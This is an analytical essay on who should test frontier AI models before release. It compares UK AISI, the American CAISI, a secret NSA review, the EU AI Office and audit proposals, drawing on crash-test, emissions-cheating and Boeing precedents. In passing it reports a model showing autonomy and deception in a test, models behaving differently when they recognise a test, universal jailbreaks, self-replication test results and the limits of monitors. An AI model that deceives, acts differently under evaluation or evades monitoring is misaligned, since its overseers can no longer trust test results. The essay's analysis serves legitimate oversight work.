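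It is the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. These figures probably describe the same money, since £240 million would last about three and a half years at that rate. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, which would cover nearly two years of the current budget.

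The institute also has close ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These connections can help its findings reach ministers and security agencies, but they don't oblige developers to act.

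By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems. It reported vulnerabilities in all of them in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some models had nevertheless become much harder to attack. The time its red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

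UK AISI may deserve part of the credit, because it reports weaknesses to developers before they release their models. But developers were also working on their safeguards, and nobody has compared these models with similar ones that the institute didn't test.

The institute also does some of the expensive work that most developers skip. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The models clearly helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain (the confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9). Another set of tests simulates parts of what a model would have to do to copy itself onto other computers. The success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

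UK AISI tests models' cybersecurity skills with hacking challenges and cyber ranges. A challenge usually tests one skill. In a range, an agent has to explore a simulated network and work out how to combine several steps into an attack, which is closer to what a real intruder does. On tasks for someone with less than a year's experience, models' success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. That year a model also completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. By December 2026 OpenAI's models had solved what The Jakarta Post called the institute's "hardest" cyber test, so UK AISI has to keep replacing its tests, just as developers do.

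The trends report is less useful for judging particular companies because the institute combines its results and avoids comparing specific models or developers. A reader learns that every system had weaknesses, but not which company's safeguards were worst. System cards provide a little of this missing detail. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

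The institute is vulnerable because developers share models with it voluntarily. In September 2026, the US government asked them to withhold new models, which showed that a foreign government can interrupt the institute's access.

### America's testing centre

CAISI, which is part of NIST, does similar work with far less money. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). Some were of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, The Decoder reports in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

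The five companies don't include Meta, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes them as all the major American frontier developers.

The centre's 40 evaluations cannot be compared directly with UK AISI's 30 systems, because a system can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can take anything from a day to several weeks. Many of the centre's evaluations were probably small, given its budget. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, and has a loan that adds about $5 million this year. Even if it had spent all $35 million on those evaluations by May, they would have cost an average of less than $900,000 each. That is near the bottom of the $0.7 million to $3.3 million range implied by the Liu memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The real average must be lower, because the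 centre also does research and works on standards.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements might give it more resources. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft agreed to build shared datasets and testing procedures with the centre and signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

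The centre has had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his equity there and moved across the country to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. NIST's director is now also the centre's acting director.

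The centre has also become less open. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre apparently kept testing, but outsiders can no longer check its methods or learn from its results.

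In the autumn the centre got its present name, CAISSI, and its ties to the White House grew closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a story in The Information that the administration planned to have three senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that in November two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

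Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move might give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because the centre had little influence when it worked at a distance from the White House. But unless the centre publishes its results, the public can't tell whether the White House is listening to the testers or telling them what to find.

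### Why the budget figures differ

The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The estimates differ because they include different American funding.

The $10 million figure is the centre's appropriation from Congress. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is using over two years, for a total of $15 million. At about $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is $88 million, which is 8.8 times the appropriation and 5.9 times the total with the loan, so both comparisons are roughly right. The total with the loan better reflects what the centre can spend this year, but the loan is temporary, so the appropriation is the better measure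 of lasting support.

The gap in staff is smaller. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. If that ratio is right, UK AISI has more money per employee, which it can spend on computing, specialist contractors or higher pay.

A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, only $5 million more than it has now with the loan. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would be slightly more than UK AISI's current budget. Kratsios told the same hearing that the centre could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector.

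### The secret review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate review when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
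2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They include operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

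The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer one week. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order does not require developers to take part, wait for the results or fix what the reviewers find, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer stays out or the criteria are too narrow. The order covers only hacking, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not bring a model within its scope. It also relies on existing budgets.

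The government has put at least part of this into practice. The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

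The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted it for review and called the process "productive". But according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review of Astra found any problems.

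The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-September the government had released 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as a very partial disclosure. In November the government declined to produce key documents despite an earlier agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

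Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA's double role, in which the agency helps to set the standard and its director then decides whether a model meets it. If the threshold is too high or the test is faulty, no outside expert has a chance to notice. Too high a threshold would let dangerous models through without review, while one that is too low would mainly waste developers' time.

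The NSA is clearly qualified for the job because it knows a great deal about how attackers break into protected systems. That justifies giving it a large part in designing the test, but other people with security clearances could still check its work. Liu also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get a considerable advantage over everyone else.

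The US government could publish the kinds of hacking ability that make a model "covered" without revealing the tasks it uses to measure them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware as a precedent. For decades, the government published the technical limits that triggered a review but classified its methods for assessing the products.

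### The EU AI Office

The EU can require AI developers to cooperate with testing, while the American and British governments only request it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

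Under EU rules, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the AI Office applies them that way, it could learn about accidents during training or internal testing that a tester brought in just before launch would miss.

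The Office normally starts by requesting documents. It can ask a developer for any information it needs to check compliance, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

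Some of the requests concerned safety and security, including how developers use independent outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. Others concerned copyright and training data. Arab48 describes a review of safety measures at more than 30 companies, but Mondaq's more detailed account gives that number for the copyright requests. It is unclear how many developers had to explain their safety testing, and the number may be much smaller than 30.

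The AI Office hasn't publicly shown that it can test a frontier model itself. It draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts, but an advisory panel can't replace a permanent team with its own computers and test tasks. Its known enforcement so far consists of requests for information.

Much of the testing will therefore stay with developers and the evaluators they choose. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, signatories normally bring in independent outside evaluators that they choose themselves and give them at least 20 business days for testing.

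Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to obey the law but must show its compliance another way.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the Office to use its powers early and concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months to set the pattern for years. The Office also faces political pressure, because President Trump threatened the EU with retaliation after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law.

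### What the network and the industry bodies share

The international network of institutes mainly shares knowledge about how to test. Its members have run joint exercises, exchanged code and logs, and published guidance on prompts, settings and scoring. Each member still negotiates separately for access to unreleased models. Britain and the United States have agreed to share research and model testing, but one government was still able to ask developers to keep models from the other.

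The network's exercises have improved its members' measurements, as with the 2024 comparison of maths scores. But the developer had already released the model tested in that comparison, so the result could not affect its release.

Among industry bodies, the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for Panoplia Laboratories' uplift trial, and MLCommons supplies test material, such as the prompts for the double-blind test of a Google model. They can do this without authority over a release, but they can't make a developer act on a bad result.

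### Has any of this changed a release?

UK AISI has the best record of finding things that developers missed. The vulnerabilities listed in the GPT-5.6 and Mythos cards are good evidence that the institute's testing adds something to internal testing, although readers can rarely judge from a card how hard each one would have been for the developer to find.

UK AISI's July 2026 test also showed how far Mythos 5 would go to solve an exercise. According to Eastern Eye, the institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting. Anthropic had seen no sign of this in its own audits. But UK AISI discovered it partly by accident, so the discovery is better evidence for the value of varied tests than for the quality of the institute's planning.

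The American centre's record is harder to judge. Transformer notes that neither of the two cards credits it with finding a vulnerability, and suggests that the British institute has been better at this work. That may be true, but the centre could also have reported problems privately or found them in classified tests. With the published assessments gone, readers can't tell whether it made useful findings in secret or found nothing.

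There is little evidence that a shared body's findings have delayed or blocked a release. The clearest interventions came from the US government in the two months after Trump signed the executive order. It used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little influence.

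The documented influence is more modest. Developers use UK AISI's findings to repair safeguards, and repairs made before launch change the product customers receive, even if they don't delay its release. OpenAI did not delay GPT-6 Astra when the institute could not finish testing whether monitoring would catch the model misbehaving. A tester that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation can persuade them to fix a known flaw but has much less leverage to get more time for testing.

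The evidence therefore only partly supports the fourth premise of the case against lab-by-lab testing, that shared infrastructure would do better. UK AISI's record shows that a well-staffed shared tester can find problems that developers overlook. But its tests supplement the developers' own, so that record can't show that it would do better by replacing them. The American centre's history shows that a government body can lose its director, its right to publish and much of its influence within a few months. Money, staff and political support probably explain the difference between the two bodies better than how far each government has centralised testing.

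No government has yet combined UK AISI's testing skills with the EU's legal powers. The AI Office could come closest if it evaluated a frontier model itself, but it would need testers who can elicit what the model can do and a secure place for them to work.

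## What are the objections to a central tester, and what does the record of other industries say?

A central tester is a single body that tests all developers' models in a jurisdiction by the same method. No country has a central tester for frontier AI that has power over releases, so the objections are partly predictions. But other industries have used shared tests and central regulators for decades, and some of the predicted problems have happened there.

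### What car crash tests have achieved

American car buyers have had something close to a central tester since 1995. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, puts cars from many makers through the same crash tests and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It publishes the ratings but can't keep a car off the market.

IIHS (2026) estimates that carmakers' improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared real death rates for cars rated good with those for cars with lower ratings, and calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had not risen. Insurers gave IIHS about $600 million over those years, or roughly $12,400 per life saved. That figure excludes what carmakers spent on redesigning their cars. The researchers also attributed the whole rise in good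 ratings to the tests, although carmakers might have made some of the improvements anyway.

Some ratings predict deaths much better than others. When two similar vehicles collide head-on, a driver whose car got a good rating in the original frontal test has a 46% lower risk of death than one whose car got a poor rating, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. In a newer test, only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. The top two grades in that test are almost equivalent, since a good rating goes with a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes and an acceptable rating with an 11% lower risk, according to the study *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*.

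Crash tests are good evidence that a shared tester with public results can improve products without the power to stop a sale. But IIHS could check its ratings only because road deaths are recorded. AI has no agreed measure of harm and no reliable count of the attacks in which each model was used, and the disasters testers worry about most may not have happened yet. Car buyers also have a personal reason to prefer a good rating, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack are usually not the people who chose the model.

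### Developers would learn to pass the test

IIHS introduced the corner test in 2012 and ran it on the driver's side. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor.

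These carmakers hadn't cheated, and IIHS had even encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. Volkswagen, however, cheated on emissions tests. Its software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure.

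The official tests did not catch the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-profit, measured emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, says that these results led CARB and the EPA to investigate, and that Volkswagen admitted the cheating after the agencies demanded an explanation.

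An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. Volkswagen could explain its cars' behaviour to regulators, but an AI developer may not know why its model behaves differently in a test. Checking a model in ordinary use, as regulators can check a car's emissions on the road, is also harder. OpenAI came close when it had its models redo tasks from employees' past coding sessions, but an outsider would need the company's records to do the same. Ordinary use also reveals little about a model's most dangerous abilities, because few users ask for help with a weapon.

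However, this objection applies even more strongly to testing by each developer, because a developer that writes its own test already knows the questions. A central tester can keep its tasks secret, and it can also change them, as IIHS did when it added a passenger-side test in 2017. But that change took five years, and models can outgrow an AI test in little more than a year.

### Everyone would share one tester's blind spots

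The crash tests also show the value of having more than one tester. IIHS ran its older frontal test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Its engineers weren't surprised, because carmakers design many models for the global market, and testers in countries where the driver sits on the right run the older test on that side. Only IIHS ran the corner test, so carmakers had less reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

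Suppose a tester has a 30% chance of missing a hazard in a model. If three such testers each examine the model and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Testers who use the same methods tend to make the same errors. Let *c* be the probability that the result depends on something the three testers share, such as a set of tasks, so that either all of them miss the hazard or none does. Otherwise, their errors are independent. The chance that all three miss it is then

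0.3*c* + 0.027(1 − *c*).

| Probability of a shared result (*c*) | Chance that all three testers miss the hazard |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% |
| 0.8 | 24.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

At *c* = 0.5, adding two more testers only reduces the risk from 30% to about 16%. A central tester with the combined budget of all three might get its miss rate that low. To match three fully independent testers, it would need a miss rate of 2.7%, which is much less plausible.

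Extra testers also raise more false alarms, and someone has to decide who is right when testers disagree. If each of three independent testers has a 10% chance of reporting a danger that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one does so is 27%.

The calculation supports having several outside testers examine the same model, but not leaving the tests to each developer. If five developers each test only their own models, each model is still examined by only one developer. That developer would miss a hazard unique to its model 30% of the time, as would a single central tester of the same skill. If a central tester adds an independent test to the developer's own, the figure falls to 9%.

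Separate testing programmes help with hazards that all the models share. The chance that five independent developers all miss such a hazard is about 0.2%. But the other developers benefit only if the one that finds the hazard tells them.

Developers' staff may also share blind spots. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. They might recognise a message as manipulation when a child would take it for friendly conversation. A central tester that recruited from the same companies could easily have the same blind spots, so it would need people with different backgrounds as well as independence from the developers.

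Brundage and colleagues describe a food-safety system with several different checks. Farmers and dairy cooperatives test raw milk, processing plants test it again when it arrives, and government regulators take random samples. Because the methods and incentives differ, one check may catch contamination that another misses. AI testing could have a similar mix, but requiring every tester to use the same tasks would remove much of the benefit.

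### Industry could capture the tester, or government could steer it

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a central regulator relies too much on the company it regulates. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it let some Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that one of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them on to the FAA. The concerns included MCAS activating repeatedly and acting on faulty sensor data. Boeing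 had also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

The report also describes cases in which FAA experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe but their managers sided with Boeing. It calls this "regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as evidence that the system itself was flawed.

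The Boeing case is evidence against a central authority that has legal power but depends on the company for its information. It is at least as strong evidence against company testing, because Boeing made the faulty assumptions and its employees did many of the checks. In a survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure from management. A 2020 law limited how far manufacturers could certify their own safety-critical systems.

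The comparison between aviation and AI is imperfect. The first crash came almost 20 months after certification, and the aircraft's design had changed little in that time. An AI developer can replace its leading model several times in 20 months, so an AI tester has less time to correct a mistake while it still matters. AI testers also have far fewer detailed rules to check a model against than aviation regulators have for an aircraft.

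AI companies could gain influence by helping to write the tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and to work with developers on new measures, such as how far AI is speeding up its own development. Developers would also supply some of the data. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's standards. She accepts that the tester needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

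CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies, because few others have the skills. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan includes no specific safeguards, such as cooling-off periods, against conflicts of interest. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, thinks CAISI is already too close to industry because it depends on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would prefer a network of institutes at universities or non-profits, with stable funding independent of commercial interests.

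Large companies could also use strict rules to keep out competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory testing and a legal way to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic (2026) proposed applying the rules only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare small start-ups, but a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

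A government could also be lenient with companies it favours or use the tester to punish those it dislikes. CAISI's closer ties to the White House make this a practical concern. Brundage and colleagues argue that spreading the work among private auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to ask a court for any penalty and could act only on specific violations, such as an inadequate independent evaluation or a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own risk assessment alone. That would limit political abuse, but it could also stop the agency's experts from acting on a danger that everyone else had missed.

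Anthropic also suggests that agencies rate independent evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. This requires a pool of evaluators. If there is only one tester and it becomes too friendly with a company, agencies have nobody else to assign.

### One site with many models would attract thieves

A facility that held the weights of every leading model would be an exceptionally valuable target. Developers would keep their own copies, so the facility would also add a second place to steal each model from. If a developer had a 5% chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year, and the better-protected central site had a 2% chance, the total chance of theft would rise from 5% to 6.9%, assuming the two risks are independent. A single successful attack on the central site could also give thieves every developer's model.

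This objection is strong against a central store of weights, but much weaker against a central team of testers. The team could hold weights only for tests that can't run on the developer's own servers, and delete the weights afterwards.

Even if a tester never holds a model's weights, a stolen login could let an attacker use versions with their safeguards removed, possibly from several companies at once. Anthropic's framework would therefore require testers with privileged access to have security in proportion to what an attacker could do with that access. Under that rule, a central tester would need very strict security.

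### Reviews would delay useful releases

A model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders fix them, and one that can design dangerous proteins may be useful for medicine. Holding back a harmless model for a month therefore delays these benefits, and a single tester that fell behind could delay releases across the whole industry.

OpenAI's blueprint would avoid this with a legal deadline. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, although the developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

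Suppose developers submit 30 models a year, as in the earlier example, and the tester can finish 24. After a year, six models are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait about three months before its test begins. Under OpenAI's rule, around six models a year would be released before the tester had finished testing them. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but not with a permanent shortage of staff. Even a tester with enough capacity for an average month would sometimes fall behind, because launches cluster, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did in September 2026.

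A tester can also reduce the number of full reviews. OpenAI wants to limit the requirement to the most capable models and to set thresholds for when an updated version needs another evaluation. This would save a lot of work, but small updates add up, so the tester would need to compare each version with the last one it fully tested, not just with the previous release.

The objection that central testing causes delay applies only if developers must wait for the results. IIHS publishes its crash ratings without holding up any sales. But a poor crash rating can protect later buyers even after a car goes on sale, while a warning about an AI model after its release may be too late if the model has already helped someone prepare an attack.

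### Outsiders know a model less well than its makers

Developers know how they trained a model, which settings bring out its best performance and where earlier versions failed. Without this knowledge, outsiders may underestimate the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI found when they tested each other's models with their own tools. Most of the relevant experts and computers are also at the companies. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go directly into the private sector.

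But outsiders also find things that the makers miss. Many companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their computer systems. Brundage and colleagues say these testers can find serious flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams have overlooked. In AI, the think tank CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. The vulnerabilities could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA attributes much of the institute's success to early political support, funding and recruits from leading labs.

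Khan differs from Brundage and colleagues on who should do the work. Khan thinks the government could evaluate models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers and private auditors would have a conflict of interest if the companies paid them. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries. UK AISI shows a government can attract good testers if it pays for them, but the American centre has had much less money. Whether the tester is public or private, recruiting from the companies would give it more knowledge but also increase the risk of capture.

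Drug regulation uses companies' knowledge of their own drugs. Companies usually pay for and run the trials, but they follow the regulator's rules, and the regulator decides whether they may sell the drug. Williams and Scurrell add that monitoring continues after approval because some long-term effects, or effects in particular groups of patients, don't appear in trials. The lesson for AI is that a developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to let it run some tests, but not to let it choose the standard or judge the result.

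However, a drug keeps the same composition after its trial, while an AI developer can change a model, its safeguards or the tools it can use within weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days. Drug trials also measure outcomes in patients, such as survival, while dangerous capability tests rely on proxies. And unlike a drug, a model can behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. An AI regulator that copied the drug system would therefore need to check the developer's tests more closely and repeat them more often.

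### National testers could conflict

If each country had its own central tester, a company that sells its models worldwide would still face several testers. CEPA warns that developers could face overlapping and confusing evaluations if every government developed its own standards. The EU, the United States and a Japanese-led G7 project are already following different approaches, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own institutes.

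National testers can also interfere with each other's work, as when the White House asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI. If an American review takes the full 30 days and European evaluators need 20 business days, a developer would wait about two months for the reviews to run one after the other, or about one month if both started at the same time.

Governments could reduce this duplication by agreeing on common standards or accepting each other's results. Khan warns that a single set of standards would be easier for the industry to shape. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA he doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards, and different risks require different expertise.

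The 737 MAX groundings support keeping some duplication. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada, among others, grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. If the FAA had been the only authority able to ground the planes, they would have kept flying longer. A second national AI tester could provide the same protection, but only if it had access to the model and could reach its own conclusions.

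## Which arrangements lie between company testing and a central tester?

Several arrangements add an outside check to a developer's own testing without giving all the testing to one body. In most of them, the outsider mainly examines whether the developer's tests and controls work, or whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. This takes fewer people and less computing power than testing every model from scratch. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass such a check easily, so the check's usefulness depends heavily on whose standard the outsider applies.

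### The White House accord

The loosest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that sets out four steps:

1. The companies monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into computer systems.
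2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports on them.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report. Trump called it "self-policing". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors, which the accord doesn't specify. Her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

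Even a strict auditor might struggle with the third step. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test. An auditor can confirm that a monitor caught the misbehaviour in a set of examples, but not that it will catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

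IT Pro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it brought in four outside assessors in November. But on 12 September Sam Altman had already promised outside evaluators more access than that, so the accord may not have changed what OpenAI did.

### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. The company might pay for the audit, though Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

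Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole.
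- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave still less to trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 in the near term for the leading companies. Until the higher levels become feasible, a company determined to hide a bad result might therefore succeed.

Each audit would also state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a finding about the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would have lapsed when the company revised them for Fable 5.2. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

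Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Developers can release several models in a year, so an annual audit can't check each release. It is better suited to finding out whether a company has competent testers and listens to them.

### Licensed private verifiers

A compulsory audit does little good if the developer can hire a lenient auditor. Some lawmakers therefore want the government to license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe a testing method. It says the law should instead set one goal, adequate protection against catastrophic risk, and let verifiers compete to find better methods. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

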